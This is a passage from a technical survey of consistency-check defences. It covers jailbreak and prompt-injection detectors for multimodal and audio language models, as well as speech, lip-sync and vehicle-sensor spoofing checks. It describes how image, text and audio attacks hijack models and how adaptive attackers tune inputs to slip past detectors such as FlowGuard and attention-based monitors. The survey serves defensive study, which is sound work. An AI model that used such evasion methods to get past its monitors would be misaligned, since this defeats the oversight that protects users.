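FlowGuard had the most trouble stopping text attacks. It cut the success rate of one, which puts many fake examples of harmful dialogue before the question, from 58% to 14%. For the strongest attack, which altered both image and text, it cut the rate from 96% to 9%. Llama Guard 4, a classifier that looks for harmful content instead of comparing channels, stopped more of the text attacks than FlowGuard in two of the three test collections. FlowGuard did better on attacks that used both inputs, and Yeon and colleagues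 recommend combining it with a defence for text.

FlowGuard also interfered less with ordinary questions than MirrorCheck and CIDER did. The table shows the share of ordinary questions that LLaVA answered correctly with each defence in place.

| Test questions | No defence | CIDER | MirrorCheck | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 79.4% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 77.1% |
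| Photographs taken by blind people | 56.2% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| Harmless questions that sound sensitive | 82.1% | 76.8% | 77.5% | 74.8% | 79.5% |

The photographs in the second row are often blurred or badly framed. CIDER and MirrorCheck generate a cleaner or new version of the picture, and Yeon and colleagues attribute the two methods' losses to errors in that step. An agent that works with security cameras or phone photographs would have the same problem. FlowGuard doesn't generate pictures, and only Llama Guard 4 did better in this row.

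The speed comparison is less certain. Yeon and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds for CIDER and 4.5 for MirrorCheck, while CIDER's developers measured about one second of added time using a different denoiser. MirrorCheck's developers reported 1.2 to 15 seconds, depending on the settings.

A false alarm rate of 2.4% is high for an agent that examines a new picture every few seconds. A stricter threshold reduced the rate to 0.1% but raised the average attack success rate from 8.2% to 14.8%. The stricter threshold is probably better for an agent that is rarely attacked.

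### Why agreement is a poor signal here

Yeon and colleagues also tested each of the four numbers alone. On a collection of attacks that spread the harmful meaning across the picture and the text, redundancy had an AUROC of about 0.32, which is worse than chance. These attacks tended to score as more normal than innocent inputs. Synergy had an AUROC above 0.88 on all three collections of attacks.

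Checking only whether the image and text agree can miss a dangerous input. In one of their examples, a user asks "What can I cook with this?" and attaches a photograph of household chemicals. Each is harmless alone, and neither makes a false claim that the other could contradict. The danger comes only from combining them. In the two-word example above, suppose the text-only and image-only runs both give the same word 90%, but the combined run gives each word 50%. Redundancy is then a perfect 1, so a check that compared only the separate runs would find nothing wrong, even though synergy is −0.53.

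A model's answers to text and images can also differ when nobody has manipulated the input. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. None of the models reasoned consistently across the three forms. The colour and resolution of the image affected the answers even when the model read the words correctly. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) cites similar findings for complex documents and for models that handle more than text and images. A builder who simply asks a model the same question through both channels and compares the answers should therefore expect false alarms.

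A builder also can't rely on the model to notice a real conflict by itself. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models give text more weight than images, so the text can override a picture that contradicts it.

FlowGuard needs the other numbers as well as synergy. Removing synergy lowered the AUROC by 0.110 to 0.125 on two collections of attacks, but removing visual uniqueness lowered it by 0.150 on the photographs taken by blind people. The model may stay uncertain about a poor photograph even when nobody has manipulated it, and the other numbers help distinguish such cases from attacks.

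### Attackers who know about FlowGuard

Yeon and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how FlowGuard worked and had full access to the model. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping the four numbers close to their average for innocent inputs. The table shows the results as the attacker put more weight on staying close to that average. The success rates are measured before FlowGuard blocks anything.

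| Weight on looking innocent | Attack success rate | Average anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

In the last row, FlowGuard can hardly distinguish the attacks from innocent inputs, but few of the attacks still work. Yeon and colleagues conclude that attackers can achieve success or stealth, but not both. The third row makes this less clear, because an AUROC of 0.781 means that a randomly chosen attack looks more innocent than a randomly chosen innocent input about 22% of the time. The table gives averages, so it doesn't show how many individual attacks both worked and got past FlowGuard.

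The attacker also made the task harder than necessary by aiming for the four numbers of the average innocent input, when any values in the range FlowGuard accepts would have avoided an alarm. An attacker who aimed for the nearest acceptable values might lose less of its success rate. The test is good evidence that FlowGuard makes attacks harder, but weaker evidence that no attack can evade it.

In a second test, the attacker altered the text and the picture separately so that each would push the model towards the same opening words, "Sure, here is". On 200 harmful questions, this attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard. Average synergy was −0.31 under attack, compared with +0.42 for matching innocent inputs. Both channels had the same most likely token, but the probabilities of the other tokens still differed, and FlowGuard compares the probabilities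 of all tokens. The attacker tried to make the channels agree but didn't try to keep synergy normal, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who tries to do both.

Attackers may be able to evade a check that looks only at the first token by delaying the harmful content. When Yeon and colleagues monitored three tokens instead of one, they caught 2.1% of the attacks that the one-token check had missed, but the check took 3.9 seconds instead of 1.3. They suggest monitoring more tokens only when the first result is close to the threshold.

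### From jailbreaks to agents

Most of FlowGuard's detailed tests used small open models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters. It also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, where attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on average, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where they succeeded 10.4% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, FlowGuard had only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, but it can't protect a model whose provider returns only text.

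The tests also used only single pictures and single questions. An agent usually works through many steps and keeps several screenshots in memory, and an attacker could spread a manipulation across them. Yeon and colleagues leave both cases to future work.

The attacker's goal is a more basic difference between these tests and an agent's situation. In most of the tests, the attacker is a user who wants a forbidden answer and often controls both channels. An agent's user is usually honest, and the danger comes from someone who controls a picture that the agent finds. Suppose a seller alters a product photograph so that a shopping agent believes a plastic kettle is steel. Neither the question nor the answer "steel" looks harmful. If the altered photograph makes the model confident, synergy may well be positive, and FlowGuard would probably not raise an alarm. MirrorCheck's tests are closer to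 this situation, because the attacker altered only the picture and wanted a false description.

One attack tested against FlowGuard resembles prompt injection, in that the picture contained written instructions. FlowGuard cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 7%. But those instructions were to produce harmful content, while an attacker may instruct an agent to do something that looks routine, such as forwarding an email. A builder would have to test such cases separately.

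A builder would also have to retrain the detector, because photographs paired with simple questions are a poor guide to what is normal for an agent that reads screenshots. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises a similar concern that results from jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals may depend on the data used to set the detectors' scores and thresholds.

Some newer detectors work without comparing channels. *SALLIE* (2026) describes one that checks the model's internal activity during a single run for signs of jailbreaks and prompt injections, whether they arrive as text or as an image. This avoids FlowGuard's extra runs, but the builder needs access to the model's internals, which few commercial providers allow.

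## Comparing speech with transcripts, lip movements and body vibration

Speech can be checked against more kinds of second channel than a document can. Another speech recogniser can transcribe the same recording, a camera can film the speaker's lips, or a sensor on the skin can pick up the vibration of the voice. An attacker can reach some of these channels more easily than others. A second recogniser receives the same audio as the first, so a single altered recording reaches both. An attacker has to get very close to the speaker to deceive a skin sensor.

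### Several recognisers on one recording

MVP-EARS, a check by Zeng and colleagues, protects one recogniser by comparing its transcript with those of others. It scores each of the other transcripts from 0 to 1 on how similar it sounds to the protected recogniser's. A classifier trained on clean and manipulated recordings then uses these scores to decide whether to raise an alarm.

With three extra recognisers, the check correctly classified 99.88% of 4,800 recordings, half of them manipulated. It missed five attacks and raised one false alarm. One false alarm in 2,400 clean recordings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.23%. A household that gives 20 commands a day would get a false alarm about every four months at the measured rate, or about every three weeks at the higher rate.

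One extra recogniser worked almost as well. Comparing two successive versions of DeepSpeech, which share the same basic design, gave an accuracy of 99.56%. Accuracy fell below 80% when Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, as the second one, because it transcribed clean speech poorly. Running the two versions of DeepSpeech in parallel added less than 0.1 seconds to a transcription that took 8.8 seconds, whereas an online service can add a long delay.

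The clean recordings came from a collection of clear speech, which has less background noise than a kitchen. In another test, Zeng and colleagues added so much noise to 118 recordings that recognisers got most of the words wrong, though people could still understand them. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the check flagged more than 90% of these recordings. Zeng and colleagues count this as a success against an attacker who wants to garble a command. But noise from a vacuum cleaner might also trigger the check, so a builder should measure false alarms in the rooms where the assistant will work.

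### Whether one recording can fool two recognisers

MVP-EARS assumes that a recording made to fool one recogniser rarely fools another. The same assumption is weaker for images. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which altered images made three other classifiers give the attacker's chosen label 11% to 40% of the time.

In one study, attempts to produce attacks that transfer between speech recognition systems failed. A published method for fooling both Kaldi and DeepSpeech produced recordings that fooled only DeepSpeech. Combining two attack methods, each aimed at a different version of DeepSpeech, never produced a recording that fooled both versions. Recordings made to fool Kaldi failed even on a copy of Kaldi with one setting changed.

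These failures show that the attacks available in 2019 were fragile, but they are weak evidence about what a more determined attacker could do. Zeng and colleagues expected transferable attacks to appear eventually. Anyone building with this check now should test it against current attacks, on the recognisers they will use.

Zeng and colleagues prepared for such attacks by simulating the similarity scores they would produce. If a recording fooled two recognisers, both would output the attacker's sentence, and their transcripts would agree as closely as they do on clean speech. The researchers therefore took the score for that pair from a clean recording and the remaining scores from manipulated ones.

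Without retraining, the check detected 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled the protected recogniser and one of the other three. The detection rate fell to between 30% and 65% when the attacks fooled two of the other three. Retraining on these cases raised it to about 98%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 3.5%, or about two false alarms every three days for the household with 20 commands a day. The retrained check has to treat a differing transcript from a single recogniser as a warning, and ordinary transcription errors also produce differing transcripts.

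The simulation used no actual audio and assumed that at least one recogniser would still transcribe the recording correctly. It therefore shows how the classifier would handle such scores, but not how hard it would be to make a recording that produces them.

Because the check compares sounds, it will probably also miss a hidden command that sounds much like the speaker's real words. Zeng and colleagues point out that this still restricts attackers, who can no longer hide whatever command they like in whatever recording they like.

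### Comparing the voice with the speaker's lips

An assistant's recognisers will all accept a played-back recording of the owner's voice, no matter how many it uses, but a camera can show that the owner's lips aren't moving.

Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, used a network called SyncNet to measure how well lips and voice match. SyncNet turns short stretches of video and sound into embeddings, which lie close together when the two match. It compares five frames of video with the sound at many moments, up to a second earlier or later, and measures the distance each time. The score is

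confidence = median distance − smallest distance

Suppose most of the distances are about 12, but one is only 4. The sound at that moment fits the lips much better than the sound at other moments, and the confidence is 8. If the smallest distance is 10 instead, no moment stands out and the confidence is 2. The check raises an alarm when the confidence is low.

Ma and colleagues tested this on recognisers that use voice and lip movements. The attacker had full knowledge of the recogniser and added slight noise to both the sound and the picture. The ranges in the table cover different amounts of noise.

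| Attacker's goal | Result without a defence | AUROC of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, noise calculated in one step | Recogniser's accuracy fell from 97% to between 10% and 38% | 0.83–0.99 |
| Wrong word, noise refined over many steps | Accuracy fell to almost zero | 0.77–0.90 |
| Chosen sentence, about half the words correct | 42–100% of attempts succeeded | 0.74–0.84 |
| Chosen sentence, every word correct | 2–77% of attempts succeeded | 0.83–0.90 |

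Refining the noise made the attack more effective and also harder to detect, because the attacker needed less noise. An assistant that rejected commands based on this check, which had an AUROC of 0.84, would miss many attacks or refuse many genuine commands.

In these manipulated clips, the person's lips and voice still produce the original words. The confidence falls because the added noise disturbs SyncNet as well as the recogniser. The check therefore detects a side effect of the noise that the attacker made no attempt to avoid. The results don't show how well the check would work against an adaptive attacker. Ma and colleagues also didn't test the simpler case of a loudspeaker giving a command while the person in view keeps their mouth shut.

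### Forged lip movements

When an agent joins a video call or watches a clip, the sender supplies both the sound and the picture. *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) describes lip-sync forgery, which changes the mouth in a video to match different audio, so the person appears to say something they never said. A forger can combine this with a cloned voice. Both channels then carry the same false message, and a check that compares them can only look for places where the forger matched them badly.

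In *Lips Are Lying*, Liu, She and colleagues (2024) present LipFD, a detector that looks for errors in timing. They observed that forgery software matches each mouth shape to the sound at that instant but neglects how speech develops over a longer stretch. For example, a forged mouth may suddenly open during a quiet moment. LipFD examines several video frames together with a picture of the sound's frequencies over the same period, as well as close-ups of the lips, face and head.

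Liu and colleagues trained LipFD on forgeries made by one program, Wav2Lip, and tested it on three:

| Forgery program | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 95% | 4% |
| MakeItTalk | 97% | 2% |
| TalkLip | 79% | 34% |

MakeItTalk animates a single photograph, so its videos lack the continuity of real lip movements. A lip-reading model guided TalkLip's training, which made its mouth movements more convincing. So a forger can train a program to remove the mismatch that a detector relies on.

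In WeChat video calls, LipFD's accuracy reached 90% when the network delay was under 100 milliseconds. Longer delays reduced accuracy because they blur the picture and put it out of sync with the sound, even in genuine calls.

It isn't clear how much LipFD gains from comparing the channels. When Liu and colleagues removed the part designed to relate lip movements to the sound, accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 95.1%. When they instead removed the part that examines the close-ups, it fell to 73%. This suggests that LipFD mostly detects visual traces of forgery around the mouth, so a builder can't rely on the sound as an independent check on the picture.

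*AV-Lip-Sync+* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison more directly. Its detector builds on AV-HuBERT, a model that had learned how lips and voice go together from videos of people speaking. For each moment, the detector calculates the difference between AV-HuBERT's representations of the lips and the sound. A classifier then uses these differences along with a joint representation of both.

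The detector classified 99% of videos correctly when Wav2Lip had altered the lips, and 97% when a cloned voice accompanied a genuine picture. Its accuracy was only 91% on two kinds of face swap, in which the audio is genuine and the mouth may still match it closely. Adding a component that analyses the whole face raised accuracy on these swaps to 98% and 96%, but that component uses only the picture.

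Each test set contained just 70 genuine and 70 forged videos, and the detector had seen every forgery method during training. Shahzad and colleagues also tested a version that used only the differences between lips and sound. It scored 95% on a mixed test set after they adjusted AV-HuBERT using forged videos, and 78% without that adjustment. Much of the higher score may therefore come from learning the traces of particular forgery programs, which may not help detect forgeries made with new ones.

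Shahzad and colleagues base their method on the premise that forgery software can't yet synchronise sound and picture perfectly. They used forgeries from a collection released in 2021, and Liu and colleagues noted in 2024 that mismatches between sound and picture were shrinking. A generator that produces speech and a moving face together could reduce them further, because it can learn how the two fit instead of adding one to the other afterwards. Neither study tested such a generator, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how the detectors would perform against one.

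An assistant with its own camera is harder to fool than one that receives a finished video, because someone who plays a false voice in the room would also have to show the camera matching lips. A television can do both, though, since the lips and voice of a real speaker on the screen will match.

### Comparing the voice with the vibration of the speaker's body

Speaking makes the skin of the face, throat and chest vibrate. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, used this to check that a command came from the owner. Their system, VAuth, uses an accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, in a pair of glasses, an earbud or a necklace. It works as follows:

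1. When the assistant hears its wake phrase, such as "OK Google", the accelerometer starts sending its readings. The assistant doesn't carry out the command until the check is complete.
2. The software filters out slow movements, such as walking and breathing, and aligns the vibration with the sound from the microphone.
3. It deletes any part of the sound during which the body wasn't vibrating.
4. It compares the remaining parts one by one. It deletes those that don't vibrate at the pitch of a human voice or whose vibration and sound differ too much.
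5. A classifier decides whether what remains of the two signals matches. If so, the assistant receives the cleaned recording.

The comparison uses a standard measure called normalised cross-correlation:

similarity(t) = Σ f(k) g(k + t) ÷ √(Σ f(k)² × Σ g(k)²)

Here *f* is the vibration, *g* is the sound, and *t* is how far the software has shifted one relative to the other. The similarity is 1 if the two signals have the same shape and near 0 if they are unrelated.

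Step 4 protects against an attacker who plays a command while the owner is talking. Suppose the owner's words have a similarity of 0.9 and the attacker's words 0.1. If the software scored both parts together with equal weight, the average would be 0.5, and the whole recording would pass a threshold of 0.4. Checking the parts separately removes the attacker's words.

Longer commands are also less likely to match by accident. Feng and colleagues derive the limit

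chance of a false match ≤ e^(−2n(threshold − average)²)

where *n* is the number of speech sounds and the average is the usual similarity between unrelated sounds. If the threshold is 0.3 above that average, the chance is at most 17% for 10 sounds and 0.5% for 30. The formula treats the sounds as independent accidents, however, and an attacker can choose them.

Eighteen people tested VAuth with 30 commands in each of the three sensor positions, both standing still and jogging. When they stood still, the system accepted more than 97% of genuine commands. It wrongly accepted 0.09% of mismatched pairs, in which the sound came from one command and the vibration from another by the same person. In a tampering check, these wrong acceptances, which Feng and colleagues call false positives, are missed attacks. The false alarms are the genuine commands that VAuth rejected, which made up less than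 3% of genuine commands. At a 3% rejection rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have to repeat one about every other day.

Two people who spoke quietly had more of their commands rejected when they wore the necklace. Jogging didn't reduce accuracy, and these two did better while jogging, apparently because they spoke louder. VAuth didn't need training on its users. Feng and colleagues trained its classifier on English speech sounds from one person, but it also worked well for speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Persian. The Korean speaker had trouble only with the glasses.

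In the tests, VAuth never matched outside speech to a silent wearer, which protects the owner against a replayed or imitated voice. Voice recognition that compares a speaker with a stored profile gives weaker protection, and Feng and colleagues found that an imitator could get past Google's Trusted Voice within five attempts. They also reconstructed each participant's commands from the features that speech recognisers use. VAuth rejected 99% of these reconstructions, although many sounded very close to the original.

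The accelerometer isn't completely independent of the microphone, because loud sound can shake it through the air. White noise at eight times the level of conversation registered from up to 30 centimetres away when the researchers aimed it straight at the sensor. Quieter noise registered only within 5 centimetres. An attacker would therefore need a powerful sound source within arm's reach of the wearer.

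The main drawback is that the owner has to wear a sensor. Feng and colleagues surveyed 952 American users of voice assistants. About 70% were willing to wear at least one version, with 48% favouring earbuds, 38% glasses and 35% a necklace. These are stated intentions from people who had just read about possible attacks, so actual use would probably be lower. The prototype added an average of 0.3 seconds to each command and needed charging once a week. It also protects only commands from people who wear the sensor, so a visitor without one couldn't use the assistant.

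### Models that take audio directly

VAuth can't help an agent that listens to a recording of other people, such as a meeting or a podcast. Some models now take such recordings directly instead of converting them to text. An agent that uses one of these models has no transcript to compare unless its builder adds a speech recogniser.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested defences for these models. The attacker altered a recording that an honest user gave to the model, but did not control the user's request. The alterations were hard for a listener to notice and made the model do what the attacker wanted.

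| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the model examples of attacks in advance | For most of the attacker's goals, the attack success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points |
| Ask the model whether its response fits the user's request | Detected 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| Hide part of the audio and measure how the model's prediction changes | AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Slightly distort the audio and measure the same change | AUROC below 0.6 |
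| Measure the model's attention to the recording and to the user's request | Detected 93% of attacks, and 98% of alarms were real |

Asking the model to review its own response almost never worked when the attack made it refuse a request or ignore the audio, because such responses look harmless.

The attention measure worked best because the altered recordings drew the model's attention away from the user's request. But when the attacker adapted to this defence, the detection rate fell to 69% and the share of alarms that were real fell to 90%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and manipulated recordings, the false alarm rate rose from about 2% to 8%. Adapting reduced the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The defence also requires access to the model's internals.

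None of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested used a second channel. They all relied on how one model handled one recording.

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, propose comparing such a model's response to a recording with its response to the transcript. A difference between the two would be a sign of manipulation. For example, the model might refuse a harmful request in the transcript but comply with the same request in the recording. They left testing this check to future work.

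Like MVP-EARS, the proposal fails if the altered recording also misleads the recogniser that makes the transcript. It would also miss an instruction spoken openly in the recording, because the transcript would include it too. A transcript leaves out music, tone of voice and background noise, so a question about any of these could produce different responses to a clean recording and its transcript. Even when the words are enough, models can respond differently to the same content in different forms, as they do with text and images.

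Kumar and colleagues warn that the comparison can multiply the cost of running the model, and suggest using it only for high-risk content. For example, an agent might compare the two responses only when a recording leads it to send a message or spend money.

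## Comparing sensors on vehicles and robots

Two sensors on a vehicle can check each other only on what both measure. The table lists the usual sensors and the comparisons each makes possible.

| Sensor | What it measures | Main weakness | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture and the direction of objects | Judges distance poorly | LiDAR or radar, on where objects are |
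| LiDAR | Distance and shape | Can't see colour; fog, heavy rain and snow degrade it | Camera, on objects; satellite receiver, on position |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed | Shows little detail | LiDAR, on distance; camera, on objects |
| Satellite receiver | The vehicle's own position and speed | Weak signals that buildings reflect | LiDAR, on position; inertial sensors, on movement |
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Errors add up over time | Satellite receiver, on movement; commands to the motors or steering |

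Software can work out a car's position by matching a LiDAR scan to a stored map. The car can then compare that position with one from another sensor, even if the two sensors otherwise have little in common. The comparison fails if the map is out of date.

### Do both sensors detect the object?

A geometric check asks whether an object that one sensor detects also appears where it should in the data from another. For a LiDAR and a camera, it works as follows:

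1. The software selects a LiDAR scan and a camera image from the same moment, or corrects for any movement between them.
2. It uses the calibration, a record of where each sensor sits and which way it points, to convert the LiDAR points to the camera's viewpoint.
3. It calculates where each point should appear in the image.
4. It groups the points into objects and draws a box around each one.
5. It looks for an object in the camera image whose box overlaps, and raises an alarm if there is none.

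The calculation in step 3, for the horizontal direction, is

pixel = image centre + focal length × (metres to the right ÷ metres ahead)

Suppose the centre of the image is at pixel 960 and the focal length is 1,000 pixels. A LiDAR point 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right should appear at pixel 1,160. If the LiDAR detects a car there and the image shows empty road, one of the sensors is wrong.

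A small calibration error matters more for distant objects. If the camera points one degree away from its recorded direction, everything in the image shifts by about 17 pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide covers 180 pixels at 10 metres but 36 at 50 metres, so the same error displaces the distant car by almost half its width. A check that tolerates this error for distant objects also lets an attacker manipulate the data about them more without being detected.

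By the same formula, a point 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right also lands on pixel 1,160, so checking against a single image can't reveal that the LiDAR distance is false. This is why the LiDAR phantoms of Hallyburton and colleagues succeeded against fusion when placed in line with a real vehicle, while the simple ones mostly failed. A radar could help because it also measures distance.

An object may also be missing from one sensor's data even when there is no attack. For example, a camera may miss a pedestrian at night that LiDAR detects easily. The check therefore has to estimate whether each sensor should have detected the object under the current conditions, and an attacker can exploit any condition under which the check allows a sensor to miss an object.

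The sensors may also share a less obvious dependency. A car moves while its LiDAR completes a scan, so software uses the car's measured motion to correct the points' positions. Zhang and colleagues describe a published attack that spoofs the satellite signal used for this correction, distorting the LiDAR data without interfering with the LiDAR itself. They doubt the attack is practical, because the attacker needs to know what the victim's LiDAR is recording. But it shows that a builder should trace where each sensor's corrections come from before treating the sensors as independent.

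### Does the object move as physics allows?

A car eight metres ahead must have come from somewhere. Unless something hid it, earlier scans should show it too. A temporal check follows each object and predicts its next position:

expected position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. If the LiDAR scans ten times a second, the next scan should place the car at 19.5 metres. A reading of 12 metres would require a closing speed of 80 metres per second, so the check would reject it.

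*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents a check of this kind, 3D-TC2, which compares the objects detected in LiDAR data with those that a motion model predicts. *ADoPT* (2023) points out that object detectors can miss small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists, so it looks for inconsistencies in the raw LiDAR points instead. *That Person Moves Like a Car* reports that PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with the way it moves, detected 96% of attacks on average in real-world experiments with misleading patterns on screens and projectors.

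A temporal check on one sensor compares its current readings with its past ones. An attacker who controls the sensor for long enough can falsify both, so a phantom object that approaches at a believable speed may pass the check. The developers of 3D-TC2 left attacks over a continuous series of scans to future work. Such attacks are harder to carry out, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than producing it in one.

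*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector designed to identify spoofed sensor data in real time by checking both spatial and temporal consistency. Combining the two makes sense because a false object must then appear in a plausible place and move plausibly. If the spatial check uses a sensor the attacker hasn't tampered with, the attacker can't pass it merely by keeping one sensor's false readings smooth over time.

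Object-tracking software can lose the history that a temporal check needs. Zhang and colleagues showed this on recorded driving data by switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The software treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track. Because the new track was less than half a second old, the software didn't predict where the vehicle would go. A temporal check that starts afresh with each new track would have nothing to compare at that moment. A builder can reduce this risk by checking for a new object that takes the place of one that has just vanished.

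### Does the vehicle respond to its own commands?

Another method, the dynamic check, compares a vehicle's sensor readings with the movement that its motor and steering commands should have produced. For example, if a drone speeds up the rotors on one side, its sensors should soon register a tilt. Someone who spoofs a sensor from outside can't directly alter the commands, so the commands are a useful second channel.

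These checks rely on physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that a physical system always has, because its state follows physical laws. For a car, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, use a standard model that treats the car as a bicycle:

turn rate = (v ÷ r) × sin β

β = arctan[r ÷ (r + f) × tan δ]

Here *v* is the speed, *δ* is the angle of the front wheels, and *r* and *f* are the distances from the car's centre of gravity to the rear and front axles. The angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves is *β*.

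Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, and its axles are 2.8 metres apart. It should turn at about 18 degrees per second. If the reported positions form a straight line, the position data may be false. The car may also be skidding on ice, and this check alone can't distinguish an attack from a loss of grip.

#### Control invariants

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built an early check of this kind for drones and small ground vehicles. They begin with a template of equations that suits a whole family of vehicles, such as drones with four rotors:

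x(next) = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

The list *x* describes the vehicle's current state, *u* is what the autopilot is directing the vehicle to do, and *y* gives the expected sensor readings. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* differ between vehicles, so Choi and colleagues record each vehicle on a series of test flights or drives and choose the matrix entries that best fit the recordings.

They then insert the check into the autopilot's program, which can be done without the source code. In each control cycle, the check calculates the expected reading and adds its difference from the actual reading to a running total. It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It also resets the total after a fixed period, so that brief disturbances such as gusts can pass without an alarm.

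In one example, sound at the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope makes the gyroscope report violent rolling. The autopilot tries to correct the false movement, and the drone crashes. The model's expected roll angle fluctuates much less than the reported one, so the check can detect the attack.

Choi and colleagues applied the method to 11 vehicles. It detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and corrupted control settings, with no false alarms in normal operation. It added less than 2.3% to the computing load.

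These results depend on Choi and colleagues' assumption that someone outside the vehicle couldn't know its internal state well enough to produce readings that fit the model. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, tested attacks designed to stay hidden from checks based on such models. The checks failed to detect them in simulators and on a real drone and rover, and the attacks could make a vehicle crash or miss its target by a wide margin.

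#### SAVIOR

Quinonez and colleagues designed SAVIOR to leave such an attacker less room. They made two main changes to the earlier approach.

First, they replaced the general linear template with the known equations for the vehicle's motion. A four-rotor drone needs 12 equations for its position, speed, angles and rotation. Test flights supply only the numbers that vary between drones, such as mass, thrust and drag. These equations are more accurate in sharp manoeuvres, when a linear model makes large errors.

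Second, SAVIOR uses CUSUM, the cumulative test described earlier, with a separate total for each sensor. Because the totals don't reset after a fixed period, an attacker can't stay below the threshold by spreading a manipulation across several periods.

In tests on a drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all simple attacks, in which the attacker added a constant error to a reading, with a false alarm rate below 2%. The earlier method, as Quinonez and colleagues reimplemented it, detected nearly all of them only with a false alarm rate of about 40%. Results on a model car were similar. Choi and colleagues reported zero false alarms for the earlier method, which is consistent with these results because a higher threshold can eliminate false alarms but miss weaker attacks.

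In two examples, SAVIOR detected false satellite positions on the drone in 0.2 seconds and an attack on the model car's camera in 0.1 seconds. The camera attack made the car calculate its position as half a metre from the line it was following. SAVIOR used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% of the car's.

SAVIOR's advantage was clearest against an attacker who knew how the check worked and kept the error in each false reading just below the alarm threshold. Since neither method could detect such an attack, Quinonez and colleagues measured the damage it caused. When the attacker falsified the altitude for 20 seconds, the drone with the earlier check crashed. The drone with SAVIOR drifted slowly from its correct altitude and recovered when the attack ended. A more accurate model allows a lower threshold, so the attacker has to use smaller errors.

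Wind can undo this advantage. Autopilots can usually cope with wind of up to about 5 metres per second, but SAVIOR's equations assume still air. In a simulation, a strong gust made the drone oscillate and raised false alarms. Adding data from a wind sensor eliminated the false alarms. Abdo, Malek and colleagues object more generally to checks that use a model of the vehicle, because any inaccuracy in the prediction leaves room for an attack.

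SAVIOR also needs at least one combination of sensor and command that the attacker hasn't corrupted. Quinonez and colleagues exclude an attacker who can falsify every sensor and motor signal.

### Satellite positions and inertial sensors

Inertial sensors don't need a signal from outside the vehicle, so a radio transmitter that fakes satellite signals doesn't directly affect them. A navigation system can use their readings to estimate how far the vehicle has moved, so a sudden jump in its satellite position will stand out.

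The prediction soon becomes less reliable, however. Software has to add up acceleration to get speed, then add up speed to get distance, and small errors accumulate at both steps. For a constant error in the measured acceleration,

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared is about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. It throws off the calculated position by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute, and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

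This drift can hide a spoofer's changes if they are gradual. The inertial sensors can rule out an 18-metre jump in the satellite position in one second, but ordinary drift could explain the same difference if it built up over a minute. Most systems also use satellite positions to correct the drift, so a slow spoofer can also shift the position predicted from the inertial sensors.

Short, sharp movements avoid this problem because drift has no time to build up. The method in GPS World predicts the antenna's position from the motion that the inertial sensors register, including small, rapid movements caused by bumps in the road. A spoofer who didn't reproduce those movements in the false signal would leave a mismatch, even if the false position changed slowly. The comparison needs millimetre-level agreement, which occurs under open sky, so reflections in a city street would probably make it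 harder.

Researchers have proposed the same comparison for aircraft. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites a 2017 method that uses inertial measurements of disturbances to an aircraft's flight to detect satellite spoofing.

Spoofing is already common in some places at sea. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a year-long investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian vessels. Where attacks are this common, a shipbuilder can set a lower detection threshold than a carmaker can.

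### How a spoofed channel took over

Self-driving cars usually fuse satellite positions with inertial data and LiDAR map matching. Many engineers expected this to defeat satellite spoofing, because the false signal would have to outweigh two accurate sources. Shen and colleagues tested this on the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo, which a self-driving taxi service in China was using.

The software uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that repeatedly predicts the vehicle's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

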